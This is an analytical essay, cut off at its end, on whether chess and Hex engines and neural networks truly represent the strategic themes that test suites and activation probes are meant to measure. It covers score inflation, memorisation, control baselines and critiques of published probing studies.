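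Search can lead an engine to the right positional move without winning material. Hyatt thought that extra search shouldn't help on a true positional test, but Uri Blass gave a counterexample in *'STS' Test Suite (v2.0)*. An engine may have an evaluation term for passed pawns, which no enemy pawn can stop, but none for candidates, which are pawns that can become passed after exchanges. A shallow search gives it no reason to create a candidate, but a deeper search reaches the resulting passed pawn, so the engine plays the right move.

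Hyatt replied that an engine with both terms would still be ahead, because it could recognise candidates at the end of its own search. He is probably right, but Blass's engine could still do well on a theme called "candidate pawns" with only the neighbouring concept and enough time, so a good score doesn't show that an engine has the concept being tested. Hyatt's remedy was to limit the search to one or ten million positions, so that the score depends mostly on the evaluation. Researchers can go further with a neural network and switch off the search altogether, though a network with many layers might still calculate short continuations internally.

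A feature other than the theme may favour the same moves, as a bonus for pawn advances does in undermining positions. Corbit unintentionally showed how much an engine can improve its test scores using features it already has. He wrote a program that adjusted an engine's evaluation constants to solve as many of 12,000 test problems as possible. The tuned engine did extremely well on test sets but lost badly in games. He gives no figures, but the program only changed the weights of existing terms, so the better scores can't have come from a new concept.

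The test positions may not be new to the engine. In *STS (v4.0)*, Corbit suspected that Rybka and Shredder had learned from the test sets, because the lines they printed were cut short, as if they came from stored results. A neural network could also memorise positions that appear in its training games. Researchers can check for this when they have the training data, and the risk of memorisation is a reason to test on unpublished positions.

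Finally, the network may play well in outpost positions just because it plays well in most positions, for many small reasons that have little to do with outposts.

But the argument doesn't need the claim that no other process would do. Its strength depends on how much more often networks that represent the theme reach a given score than equally strong networks that don't. Suppose that 70 percent of the networks that represent outposts would solve at least 80 positions, and that 50 percent of equally strong networks that don't would do the same. Then a score of at least 80 multiplies the odds that a network represents outposts by 0.7 / 0.5 = 1.4. These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. A high score is only weak evidence unless few networks that don't represent outposts would reach it.

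### Bright's 93 out of 100

Bright is the best documented case of a score that rose for some other reason. On 10 January 2009, Corbit published a run at 45 seconds per position in which Bright solved 44 undermining positions, while most of the other engines solved between 81 and 89. Three days later, Siemelink reported the 93 for his unreleased version 0.4a, which had better king safety than version 0.3a.

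An engine appeared to more than double its score on a theme that its author couldn't define, mostly because of a fault in the log. In 44 of Bright's 56 misses, the log repeats the move from the position before. In position 6, for example, White is to move, but the log lists the Black queen's move from b8 to c8, which Bright had chosen for Black in position 5. Bright's run was also shorter than the normal runs, at about 45 minutes instead of 76, so Bright probably searched fewer than 60 of the positions.

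If we drop every position where the log repeats the previous move, including two that happened to count as solved, Bright solved 42 of the remaining 54, or 78 percent. This roughly agrees with swami, who said Siemelink had reported scores in the 80s or 90s at a minute per position.

| Bright | Time per position | Undermining positions solved |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version, as logged | 45 s | 44 of 100 |
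| Earlier version, without repeated moves | 45 s | 42 of 54 |
| Version 0.4a | about 14 s on average | 93 of 100 |
| Version 0.4a | 2 s | 77 of 100 |
| Material only | 2 s | about 30 of 100 |

So the real rise was probably from about 78 to 93. Siemelink called king safety *a* main difference, so he had presumably changed other things too. He also ran the test on his own computer, which may have been faster than Corbit's.

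The log also allows a rough check on whether king safety explains the rise. Of the 100 top-scored moves, 42 advance the f-, g- or h-pawn, the moves that a bonus for attacking a castled king would most often favour. Among the 54 usable positions, the earlier Bright had already solved 21 of the 23 with such an answer, but only 21 of the other 31, so it had little left to gain from these pawn advances. Even if version 0.4a solved all 42 of those positions, it must have solved at least 51 of the other 58, or 88 percent, compared with 68 percent before. A tendency to push pawns at the enemy king therefore doesn't seem to account for most of the gain, though king safety could still have helped where the king had castled on the other side, or by making Bright stronger in general.

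It is unclear what improved Bright, but it is very unlikely to have been a new term for undermining, since Siemelink would have had to write it without knowing what the word meant. A mixture of other terms and search was enough for 93 positions. For hand-written engines, this is a direct counterexample to the premise that no other process could reach such a score. The neural networks that researchers study are usually stronger than Bright and have learned many more features, so they have at least as many other ways to reach it.

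### A table of right moves

Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), gives a reason to doubt the last premise, that choices which depend on a theme need a state that carries it. He argued that two systems could behave alike in every actual and possible situation and still differ in the processing behind the behaviour, and that this difference could decide whether the behaviour was intelligent. His example was a machine whose programmers had stored a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to a certain length. It would answer questions as an intelligent person would, but by looking up the reply.

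It is easy to build a lookup table that earns all 15,000 points on the STS, since it needs only the 1,500 positions and their top-scored moves. A single contrast position would expose it, because that position isn't in the table. Block's argument concerns a complete table, which would pass every contrast position too. If the outpost is removed, the complete table gives a different move. Its choices depend on outposts as they should, but it has a separate entry for each outpost position and no state common to all of them. Similarly, an engine that uses complete tables for endings will place its king perfectly without any notion of king activity.

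*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's lack of intelligence shows in what it says, not in how it works inside. The reply may work for conversation, but it is hard to apply to chess, because a complete table would play flawlessly and nothing in its moves would show that it lacked intelligence.

No real network is a complete table, because there are too many chess positions to store. A network that plays well in positions absent from its training data must reuse the same computations in many of them. This makes a shared state for outpost positions more likely, but the shared states may represent only the separate features of an outpost. Suppose a network adds 0.15 pawns for a knight that a pawn protects and another 0.15 for a knight that no enemy pawn can ever attack. A knight on a true outpost gets 0.30, so the network will often move a knight to one, even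 though it has no state that represents the combination.

A tester could distinguish this network from one with a proper outpost state by supplying one ingredient at a time. The first network gives 0.15 to a knight that a pawn protects but an enemy pawn can chase away, while a network that rewards only the combination gives it nothing. The two networks would usually agree on the STS outpost positions, and people who found the ingredients in a network might reasonably disagree about whether it represents outposts.

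### Engines with different profiles

After the second theme came out, Natarajan noticed that some engines were clearly better at undermining and "fantastically bad" at open files and diagonals, while others were the reverse. This is the best evidence against the suspicion that a theme score only reflects general strength. If the suite measured only strength, a stronger engine would tend to beat a weaker one by a similar margin on every theme.

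The published scores support it less well than one would hope. In *'STS' Test Suite (v2.0)*, Natarajan named Booot and Bright as better at undermining, but said he needed to run them again. In his table for open files at ten seconds per position, Bright solved 79, the fourth-best result of 60 engines, and Booot solved 50. On undermining, Booot had solved 48 of 100 positions in a run that took under four minutes in total.

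Four other engines appear in both Corbit's undermining log and Natarajan's table.

| Engine | Undermining, 45 s | Open files, 10 s | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaric | 87 | 72 | 15 |
| Aristarch | 86 | 65 | 21 |
| Baron | 83 | 66 | 17 |
| Alfil | 82 | 63 | 19 |

All four score lower on open files, partly because they had less time. Their drops range from 15 to 21, a spread well within sampling error, so they have much the same profile. The same caution applies to the full suite, since nearly every engine in Ferdy's thread does much better on recapturing than on avoiding pointless exchanges.

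Gaviota is a more convincing case. The user michiguel reported in Natarajan's thread that an unreleased version solved 67 open-file positions at ten seconds, the same number as Crafty. He warned that Gaviota was nowhere near as strong as Crafty, and thought that its 56 on undermining gave a truer picture. Baron and Aristarch were about level with Gaviota on open files, solving 66 and 65. But Gaviota solved 71 undermining positions in a minute, while Baron solved 83 and Aristarch 86 in 45 seconds. By the usual standard, gaps of 12 and 15 are about the smallest that would show a difference between two engines. Gaviota's lower score was probably not due to luck alone, though the computers differed and it is one engine among dozens.

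Gaviota therefore seems to have lacked something that helps with undermining and matters less for open files. General strength doesn't explain that, but a missing feature would, and that feature needn't be the theme itself. For example, Gaviota may have undervalued pawn advances of every kind. Three other themes in the suite also consist of pawn moves, so they can be used to check this. If Gaviota trailed equally on all four themes, the trouble was with pawn moves. Trailing only on undermining would make a much better case that it lacked something specific to that theme.

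Differences between themes in an engine's profile can also disappear with more search. At ten seconds per position, Gaviota solved 11 more open-file positions than undermining positions, but at a minute it scored 71 on both. A search engine's profile is most informative at a short time limit, and the problem doesn't arise for a network that plays without search.

### What a low score shows

Conversely, a system can fail a test despite having the knowledge it tests. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies a distinction from linguistics to machines. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when expressing that knowledge. Native speakers of English sometimes say "swimmed", but nobody concludes that they don't know the past tense of "swim". *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) makes the same distinction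 for language models.

Firestone's example from psychology resembles the chess problem. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, yet they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface. Babies may have too little control over their hands to show what they know, so psychologists measured how long they looked instead.

In the comparison by Ruoss and colleagues, AlphaZero's value output alone solved about 26 percentage points more of the puzzles than its policy alone. So on at least that share of the puzzles, the network contained enough information to find the answer, but a test of the policy alone would have recorded a failure. Those puzzles were mostly tactical, but a policy could miss outpost moves in the same way while the value output rated the resulting positions correctly. The network would then represent the theme even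 though its policy didn't use it.

A theme can also affect an engine's choice but be outweighed by something else. Suppose an engine gives a knight on d5 a bonus of 0.30 pawns and a rook on an open file 0.35. It will play the rook move instead of the credited knight move, even though it counted the outpost in the knight move's favour. Sometimes the theme itself causes the failure, as when Crafty missed two outpost positions by putting a knight on d5. If an engine scores low because it always rushes to occupy outposts, the score is a poor reason to say that it has no notion of them.

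Time limits are harder to judge, and Hyatt's and Firestone's advice conflicts. Firestone advises removing constraints that prevent a system from showing what it knows. Hyatt wanted to keep the search short, because an engine with enough time finds the move without the knowledge being tested. Which of them is right depends on the theme. An engine with an outpost bonus can apply it after searching one move ahead, so a short limit doesn't hide that knowledge. An engine that recognises weak pawns may have to search several moves ahead before the pawn it undermines becomes weak, which may take more than a tenth of a second. When extra time raises the score, as it did for Gaviota, the tester can't tell from the score whether the time let the engine use its knowledge or let it find the moves without it.

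A low score is still some evidence that a network doesn't represent outposts. With the invented percentages from before, 30 percent of the networks that represent outposts would solve fewer than 80 positions, compared with 50 percent of the others, so a low score multiplies the odds that a network represents them by 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. The evidence is stronger once the tester has removed the obvious obstacles to a high score. Firestone describes a chimpanzee called Nim, whose keepers taught him sign language in case only his vocal tract prevented him from speaking. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which made it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the capacity. A tester could similarly check a network's policy and value separately, on positions where two strong engines agree on the credited move and the outpost is the only reason to play it. A network that still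 preferred other moves, and rated positions with the outpost no higher than the same positions without it, probably wouldn't be representing outposts in the second or third sense. A probe might still find outposts in its activations, because the pawn positions are part of its input.

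## Behavioural tests and probes compared in Hex

To check whether a network that succeeds on themed positions also represents the theme, researchers need to test its play and probe its activations. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) did both in *Evaluation beyond Task Performance*, using an AlphaZero-style agent that plays the board game Hex. Their behavioural tests were positions in which the agent must use a concept to win, and they trained probes to detect the same concepts in its activations. They did this with about 20 copies of the agent saved during training, so they could also see whether the agent played the right moves before or after the probes could detect the concepts.

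### Why Hex suits the question

Hex players take turns placing pieces on empty cells of a board of hexagons, and pieces never move or leave the board. On the 9×9 board in this study, Black tries to build an unbroken chain from top to bottom, and White from left to right. There are no draws, and Black, who moves first, can always win with perfect play.

Much of the skill in Hex is seeing when two groups of pieces are effectively connected. The simplest case is the bridge, in which two Black pieces don't touch but share two empty neighbouring cells. If White fills one cell, Black fills the other, so White can't separate them.

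*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush and colleagues, 2025) defines a concept as a mapping from every input to one of a fixed set of classes. The presence of a bridge in Hex fits this definition because a program can check any board for one. The STS label "undermining" has no such mapping.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained the agent by self-play. Its network has eight layers, and it searches 64 positions per move. As Black it won 92 percent of its games against MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards of this size. Since Black can always win, the agent must have made a losing mistake in each game it lost.

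### Positions that require the concept

Lovering and colleagues took nine concepts from guides for Hex players. Seven are positive, meaning that they help a player connect or defend:

- The bridge and three larger templates, called the crescent, trapezoid and span, connect pieces inside the board.
- Edge templates connect a piece to the side of the board.
- Two concepts concern ladders, in which an attacker pushes forward and the defender must block every move. In a bottleneck the defender holds out, while an escape is a piece in the ladder's path that lets the attacker break through.

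The two negative concepts are dead cells and captured cells, which neither player should fill. A dead cell can't affect the result whatever its colour, and a captured cell is one that a player can make dead.

To build a bridge test, a program places the bridge's two Black pieces at random. It links them to the top and bottom edges and extends White's chains from the left and right up to the gap. Then it adds enough random pieces to make the position valid. White plays into the bridge, and Black must fill the other cell to win. Each concept has 100 test positions, as many as an STS theme, and the researchers repeated the tests with three random seeds.

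The positions have to be forced because the agent's training doesn't reward quick wins. In one position, Black could end the game at once, but in most of 100 runs the search gave a higher probability to a move that would win a turn later. In another endgame that Black was sure to win, the agent took more moves than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations. When the researchers left White's chains unconnected, so that Black had time to spare, the agent passed fewer tests, though it may still have recognised the bridge.

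Dead and captured cells need a different test because there is no winning move to find. The agent plays the game out against itself and fails if it fills one of those cells.

### Probes with a shuffled control

For each concept, the program also made about 2,500 boards, some with the template and some without. In the boards without it, the program scatters the pieces that would have formed the template but keeps the numbers of pieces matched, so a probe can't succeed just by counting pieces. The researchers trained a linear probe for each layer on about 2,000 boards and tested it on the other 500.

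A probe might still learn to spot the template by itself, with little help from the network. To measure this, the researchers moved the contents of every cell to another cell by a fixed random rule. The shuffled board carries the same information, but its pattern means nothing in Hex. They trained new probes on the shuffled boards and calculated

selectivity = accuracy on real boards − accuracy on shuffled boards

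Suppose a probe detects bridges with 95 percent accuracy on real boards and 75 percent on shuffled ones. Its selectivity is 20 points, and only those 20 points are evidence that the network has made bridges easier to find.

### What the agent learned

| Concepts | Behaviour at the end of training | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge, crescent, trapezoid, span, edge | Uses them to win forced positions | High selectivity |
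| Ladder escape, bottleneck | Uses them to win forced positions | Low selectivity |
| Dead cells, captured cells | Fills useless cells in about 25% of tests | Weaker than for other concepts |

Five of the nine concepts pass both kinds of test clearly. The ladder concepts have low selectivity because probes detect them easily even on shuffled boards. Lovering and colleagues suggest this is because ladders run along the edges and have fewer possible arrangements.

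The failures with dead cells are hard to interpret. Filling one does not change the result if the game is already won, so the agent may do it whether or not it recognises that the cell is dead. The weaker probe results suggest that the agent also learned less about dead cells, which rarely affect the game result it is trained on.

Lovering and colleagues also distinguish short-term from long-term concepts. A bridge is short-term when its pieces already reach both edges, so that using it wins the game. It is long-term when it stands alone in the middle of the board, where it helps but does not decide the game. Probes found short-term concepts best in the final layers and long-term concepts best in the middle layers, in agents with both two and four layers. They see a similar pattern in the chess probes of McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*.

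In all the forced positions for the positive concepts, the template is connected to the edges, so these positions test only short-term use. For a lone bridge in the middle of the board, which is closer to a strategic advantage in chess, there are probe results but no test of whether the agent uses it well.

### Search passes before probes find the concept

The agent with search began to improve on the tests about halfway through training, and the policy alone improved later. The agent's ability with the bridge developed at about 60 percent of training. Before then, the search had started to score the right move well above the average move, but not highly enough for the agent to play it.

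Lovering and colleagues compared behaviour with representation by recording when each behavioural test and probe result first rose 5 percent above its starting level. The behavioural tests improved before the probes, although both levelled off near the end of training. Their explanation is that search finds the concepts first and the network learns them later, which fits the way AlphaZero's policy learns from search.

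The order is less certain than the explanation. A 5 percent rise in a pass rate may not be comparable to the same rise in a probe's accuracy, and the saved copies of the agent are about 5 percent of training apart. The agent's playing strength rose in the same period, so many abilities were improving together. The researchers checked whether the agent had first learned which cells are neighbours, but that knowledge also began to improve only after the first gains on the tests.

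The search also probably did not discover anything as general as a concept. In the bridge test, Black's reply completes the chain and ends the game, so looking one move ahead is enough. Yet the agent improved only halfway through training, which suggests a search of 64 positions needed better guidance from the network to find even this move reliably. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that every forced position could be described as interrupting a chain that is about to win. They reply that results differ between concepts, so the concept still matters. But a general habit of blocking chains would also work better on some templates than others.

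### What this does to the inference from success

In the Hex results, an agent with search went through a period of training when it was already passing more behavioural tests but the probes showed no improvement. Success on the tests during that period would have been misleading evidence of understanding, because that inference assumes no other process could find the moves, and the search that trained the network could find them.

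By the end of training, the behavioural tests and probes mostly agreed. The agent used the five clearest concepts, and probes found them in its activations, but it did worse on both measures for dead and captured cells. This gives some support to inferring that a network represents a concept when it passes a behavioural test, at least once training is finished. However, the agent learned to use all seven positive concepts, so there was no positive concept it failed to use for comparison. The other three agents came from the same project and were trained in the same way, so they add little independent evidence.

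The researchers also did not show that the agent uses what the probes detect. They say they ran no counterfactual study, such as testing whether the agent misplays a bridge on the boards where it fails to recognise one. Research on Othello has gone further. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes how researchers read the board from the activations of a network that predicts moves, then tested whether that information affects its predictions, including on boards that no legal game could produce.

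### Later studies in other games

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the Hex study's whole design in another board game, but a few are relevant to its conclusions.

Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, found that models' play improved without a matching change in probe results. They used reinforcement learning to train three small language models to play Tic-Tac-Toe, where a program can list the best moves in all 5,478 positions. Before training, the models found a best move in 0.4 to 8 percent of cases, even when the researchers enforced the right answer format. After training, they did so in 27 to 76 percent.

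The researchers also trained probes to detect properties such as whose turn it is, whether a player must block, and which boards are rotations or reflections of each other. A probe that guessed would score 0.5, and a perfect one would score 1. In the model they report in detail, none of the six scores changed by more than 0.005 between the start and end of training. Several were already perfect at the start, but the scores for strategic situations and symmetry did not rise even though they were below 1.

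This is nearly the opposite of the Hex result, where performance on probes and behavioural tests improved over the same training run. One likely reason is that a language model has already read a lot of text before it trains on the game, whereas the Hex network has no earlier training. Nagar and Tan also probed the models at the end of the prompt, so they would have missed anything a model worked out while writing its answer.

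The best model found a best move 73 percent of the time when the prompt described the board in words, but 44 percent when the prompt drew it with text characters. Accuracy should have dropped much less if the network represented the position independently of its format, so this result makes the gains look less like an understanding of the game.

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) challenge Lovering and colleagues' view that failure in a forced position is good evidence that the agent doesn't represent the concept. Sandmann and colleagues converted the activations at each layer of a Leela Chess Zero network into move probabilities. In many tactical puzzles, the right move had the highest probability at a middle layer, but another move did in the final output. They collected 8,648 such positions, compared with 23,601 that the network solved under the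 same selection rules. In 97 percent of the 8,648, the network's value output rated the position after the right move higher than the position after the move it chose.

The network usually replaced a sacrifice or another forcing move with a quiet one. This lowers its score on tactical puzzles but might raise it on STS positions, where the answer is often a quiet move, even if the network does not represent the theme.

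*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares two Go networks, one with transformer blocks, which connect distant parts of the board, and one without. The network with transformer blocks recognised 80 percent of ladders, which are long zig-zag chases across the board, while the other recognised 59 percent. Their win rates against the same opponents were closer, at 61 and 54 percent. A test of one defined concept can therefore show a weakness that overall results mostly hide.

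### Forced positions and definitions in chess

The warning about search applies almost unchanged to chess, so STS scores for the policy or the value alone are better evidence about a network than scores with search. Even then, a failure may come from the last few layers rather than from a missing representation.

The shuffled control also carries over to chess. A researcher could rearrange the squares of every outpost position by one fixed rule, train new probes on the shuffled boards, and subtract their accuracy from that of probes trained on the real boards. The rule should preserve the side to move and the number of each kind of piece.

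The method used to build the Hex tests carries over only to chess themes with an exact rule, such as outposts. Even for those themes, generated boards may look unlike any position that arises in the network's games. The STS has an advantage here because most of its positions come from engine games.

The forced positions carry over least to chess. In Hex, a template that reaches both edges decides the game, and a program can construct such a position directly. In chess, an outpost on d5 rarely decides the game at once. If a tester kept only the chess positions in which every move but one loses, most of them would be tactical. If the tester allows several reasonable moves, as the STS does, an engine can choose another good move without having missed the theme. The Hex agent's lower scores in unforced positions reflect a milder version of the same problem.

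The agreement between behavioural tests and probes at the end of the Hex training doesn't justify concluding that a player with a high STS score represents the theme being tested. Lovering and colleagues found this agreement for short-term concepts, in positions that required them. But most STS themes are lasting advantages, and a player can often find the credited move for another reason.

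## Looking for themes in a network's activations

Lovering and colleagues used shuffled boards to measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe rather than the network. The same problem arises in chess, but the study that probed a network for STS themes reports no such check.

### Training a probe

A researcher first collects labelled positions, for example 100 with an outpost and 100 without. The network processes each one, and the researcher records the activations r at one layer. The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and turns the sum into a probability:

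p = σ(vᵀr + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Suppose a layer had only two activations, 0.9 and 0.2, and the probe had weights 2 and −1 and b = −0.5. The sum is 1.1 and σ(1.1) = 0.75, so the probe gives a 75 percent chance of an outpost. Training adjusts the probe's weights until these probabilities fit the labels as well as possible, while the network stays the same.

The researcher then tests the probe on positions left out of the training. A layer with 1,024 activations gives the probe 1,024 weights, enough to fit almost any labels on 160 positions, even wrong ones. Most researchers also add a penalty on the size of the weights, which pushes many of them to zero.

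### What the accuracy has to beat

If half the test positions have an outpost, guessing is right 50 percent of the time. A probe can be much more accurate than that without showing anything about what the network learned.

One way to assess a probe trained on a network's activations is to compare it with a probe trained on the raw board. For example, suppose the probe must decide whether d5 is an outpost for White. If each White pawn on c4 or e4 has a weight of 1 and each Black pawn on c6, c7, e6 or e7 has a weight of −2, then by the usual rule d5 is an outpost exactly when the weights sum to more than 0.5. A probe could therefore answer perfectly from the board alone, so 100 percent accuracy on the network's activations would not be impressive.

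The question whether White has an outpost anywhere is harder. Consider four positions with one pawn each:

| White pawn | Black pawn | Does White have an outpost? |
|---|---|---|
| c4 | g6 | yes |
| g4 | c6 | yes |
| c4 | c6 | no |
| g4 | g6 | no |

Each pawn appears once in a "yes" row and once in a "no" row, so the two "yes" sums have the same total as the two "no" sums, whatever the weights. This means no simple probe on the raw board can get all four right. If a simple probe on the activations gets all four right, some layer has combined the pawns in a useful way.

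Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, probed the input and first hidden layer of Stockfish 14.1's network for terms from Stockfish's older hand-written evaluation. Every term was easier to predict from the hidden layer than from the input. The probe's score more than quadrupled for "winnable", which lowers the evaluation in endings that are hard to win, but hardly rose for "space", which concerns safe squares in the centre. Winnable also explained much of the network's evaluation, while space explained very little.

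A probe can do better on a network's activations than on the raw board even if training contributed nothing. A network with random weights also mixes its inputs, and some of the mixtures will happen to be useful to a probe, so researchers should also probe an untrained copy. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes such a comparison by Karvonen and colleagues, who used dictionaries, which break activations down into simpler features, on a transformer trained on the moves of chess games. The best dictionaries scored 0.85 out of 1 for reconstructing the board, compared with 0.01 for dictionaries trained on the activations of an untrained copy. But when pieces on their starting squares counted, dictionaries also scored 0.52 at the trained network's first layer, where probes found little information about the board. Many pieces stay on their starting squares for a long time,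 so a method can place them correctly without using information about the current position.

A third comparison uses shuffled labels. Nagar and Tan shuffled the labels for their Tic-Tac-Toe probes 999 times and trained a new probe each time. These probes scored 0.50 on average, the same as guessing, and 0.61 at best. With the real labels, their probe for the strategic situation scored 0.65, more than any of its shuffled versions, so its score is unlikely to be luck. But it scored the same before the language model had trained on the game. Passing this test therefore shows that a probe can predict the label, but doesn't show that training on the game made this possible.

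*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a stricter control for language models, using random labels that only the probe itself can learn. It also introduced selectivity, the measure that Lovering and colleagues adapted for Hex. In part-of-speech tagging, simple probes were more selective than multi-layer probes of similar accuracy. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, treats low selectivity as a sign that we can't tell what the probe has used. High selectivity doesn't replace the comparison with an untrained copy of the network, because random labels don't show what training added.

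### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues brought this method to chess in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*. They defined a concept as any function that takes a position and returns a number. Some concepts came from Stockfish 8's evaluation, and another 116 were short programs they wrote, such as one that checks for a bishop pair. They took positions from 100,000 games and trained a separate probe for each concept at each of the 20 layers and at many stages of AlphaZero's training, starting with the untrained network. Each yes-or-no concept had at least 50,000 training positions, half with the concept and half without. As controls, they also trained probes on the raw input, and probes to predict random numbers instead of a concept.

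Many concepts became much easier to predict as training went on. A probe of the trained network's activations after ten layers explained more than 75 percent of the variation in Stockfish 8's total evaluation. Some pawn concepts stayed almost unpredictable throughout training, perhaps because the penalty on the probe's weights discourages using features spread over many squares.

McGrath and colleagues warn that a probe can't distinguish a concept from something that usually occurs with it. In all 12 of the positions where their probe for Stockfish's evaluation erred most in White's favour, White could capture Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange. Stockfish's evaluation doesn't have to account for such captures, because its search plays the exchange out.

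### STS themes in a transformer that plays without search

Lomasov and colleagues probed the 270-million-parameter transformer of Ruoss and colleagues for six STS themes, which they describe as expert-curated. To test whether the themes carry over to unfamiliar positions, they also collected 240 positions from Chess960, a variant that starts with the back-rank pieces shuffled. Players rated above 2200 labelled these positions, 40 for each theme. The transformer plays Chess960 much worse than ordinary chess, at close to amateur level.

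They used three kinds of probe. For a **concept vector**, they look for a direction v along which a position with the theme scores higher than a position without it. They adapted this from work on vectors built from AlphaZero's search. For B pairs of positions, with activations r⁺ for the one with the theme and r⁻ for the other, they minimise

L(v) = λ‖v‖₁ + (1/B) Σ max(0, vᵀr⁻ − vᵀr⁺)

The sum penalises pairs in the wrong order, and the other term keeps most of the weights at zero. As printed, the formula reaches its lowest value, L = 0, when every weight is zero, and that vector separates nothing. The training must have avoided this, perhaps by requiring a minimum gap between the two scores, but the paper doesn't explain how.

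The second probe is **logistic regression**, the simple probe described above. The first two probes use only the activations at the symbol from which the transformer estimates how good a move is. The third, a **small neural network**, uses the activations at all 79 symbols.

The researchers probed layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 of the 18. In each of four scenarios they used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the positions into five parts and tests on each part in turn:

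- Scenario I: train and test on standard chess.
- Scenario II: train on standard chess and test on Chess960.
- Scenario III: train and test on both together.
- Scenario IV: train and test on Chess960 only.

The table gives the percentages for the first two scenarios.

| Theme | Concept vector, I | Concept vector, II | Logistic regression, I | Logistic regression, II | Neural network, I | Neural network, II |
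|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight outposts | 83.6 | 72.4 | 79.6 | 67.9 | 62.3 | 53.1 |
| Pawn play in the center | 85.7 | 74.6 | 81.8 | 72.6 | 66.8 | 56.7 |
| Advancing the f-, g- or h-pawn | 84.6 | 75.8 | 77.2 | 70.4 | 65.3 | 59.2 |
| Advancing the a-, b- or c-pawn | 83.3 | 76.5 | 77.0 | 72.5 | 63.4 | 56.2 |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3 | 71.3 | 72.9 | 63.3 | 59.8 | 53.4 |
| Center control | 77.2 | 72.9 | 70.6 | 69.2 | 57.2 | 51.9 |

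The accuracies are highest in layers 2 to 5 and fall to between 50 and 65 percent by layer 15. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the transformer relies on memorised patterns, and that its later layers move away from human concepts as they get better at choosing moves.

Concept vectors have a higher reported accuracy than logistic regression, but the two figures may measure different things. The appendix gives a rule for classifying a single position with the other two probes, but not with concept vectors. If the accuracy of concept vectors is the share of pairs they put in the right order, it will naturally be higher. Assuming the scores follow two equally wide normal distributions, a probe that classifies 79.6 percent of single positions correctly, as logistic regression does for outposts, would put about 88 percent of pairs in the right order. The concept vectors' 83.6 percent for outposts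 would then be slightly worse.

The neural network's weak results don't show that information is missing either. The network can do everything the logistic regression does by ignoring 78 of the symbols and setting its other weights suitably. It scores 17 points lower on outposts, probably because it had too few training positions or too strong a penalty. Lomasov and colleagues instead take its low scores as a sign that information spread over the whole sequence becomes "increasingly alien".

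### The drop on Chess960

According to the abstract, accuracy drops by 10 to 20 percent on Chess960. In the table, the 18 drops range from 1.45 to 11.68 percentage points and average 7.6. Only four reach 10 points. Even relative to accuracy on standard chess, the largest drop is 15 percent, and eight of the 18 are below 10 percent.

The drop is probably real on average, because accuracy falls for all six themes with all three probes, but the figures for single themes are uncertain. With 40 Chess960 positions for a theme and, say, 40 without it, an accuracy of 72 percent has a standard error of about 5 points. The outpost drop of 11 points is about two standard errors, and the drop for center control is less than one. Center control looks the same in both variants and has the smallest drops of the six themes, yet Lomasov and colleagues cite it as evidence that the transformer confuses the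 principle with particular set-ups.

Probes trained only on Chess960 often do worse on Chess960 than probes trained on standard chess, which the paper describes as counterintuitive. With logistic regression, this happens for all six themes. The amount of training data could explain it. With five-fold cross-validation, a probe trained on Chess960 has about 32 training positions with the theme, while one trained on standard chess has up to 100.

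Memorisation may explain the drop, but there are at least two other possible causes. Natarajan and Corbit's outpost theme includes knight retreats and other manoeuvres, so if the Chess960 annotators chose positions with real outposts, the training and test sets cover different concepts. The probes also use the activations for the transformer's chosen move, which may fit the theme less often in Chess960 because the transformer plays worse there.

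A probe on the raw board would help show why accuracy drops on outposts. If its accuracy also fell by 11 points, the drop would come from the positions rather than the transformer. Lomasov and colleagues don't report a raw-board probe, an untrained network or shuffled labels.

Part of a concept vector's lead over guessing can carry over despite a drop. For outposts, the lead shrinks from 33.6 points to 22.4, so two-thirds of it remains.

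### What the probes may have picked up

A probe also needs positions without the theme. Lomasov and colleagues call these boards without the concept, but don't say how they chose them. If the boards came from the other themes, many may contain the concept, since the STS label only gives the group in which Natarajan placed a position. Lomasov and colleagues say they left out overlapping themes, but they kept both knight outposts and center control, and about half of the top-scored outpost moves put a knight on a central square.

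A network that detects outposts correctly can score poorly against labels like these. Suppose that 60 percent of the positions labelled as outposts contain one, as do 25 percent of the positions in the other themes. A perfect outpost detector would match the labels on 60 percent of the first group and 75 percent of the second, for an average accuracy of 67.5 percent. These shares are invented, but if they were right, a probe that scored 83.6 percent against the labels would have to be using something other than outposts.

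The pattern in the activations could reflect the move rather than the theme, because Lomasov and colleagues recorded the activations for the move that the transformer chose. Ruoss and colleagues encode a move as a single symbol for its starting and destination squares. Only a knight can go from c3 to d5, so the symbol for that move is enough to identify the piece. All 100 top-scored moves in the outpost theme are knight moves. If the transformer moved a knight in 88 of the 100 outpost positions and in 20 of 100 others, the rule "a knight move means an outpost" would be right 84 percent of the time.

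The table fits this explanation. In four of the six themes, the answers move only one kind of piece, a knight or a pawn. On standard chess, all three probes are more accurate on each of these four themes than on open files or center control, where the answers move several kinds of piece. With concept vectors, accuracy ranges from 83.3 to 85.7 percent on the four themes and is 77.2 and 78.3 percent on the other two. This isn't proof, because the four themes may be easier to recognise from the board. Training a probe on the move symbol alone would help to settle the question, as would recording the activations for the same kind of move, such as a king move, in every position.

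The paper's examples don't help readers to see what the probes were looking for. Its appendix promises concepts from the STS and shows four:

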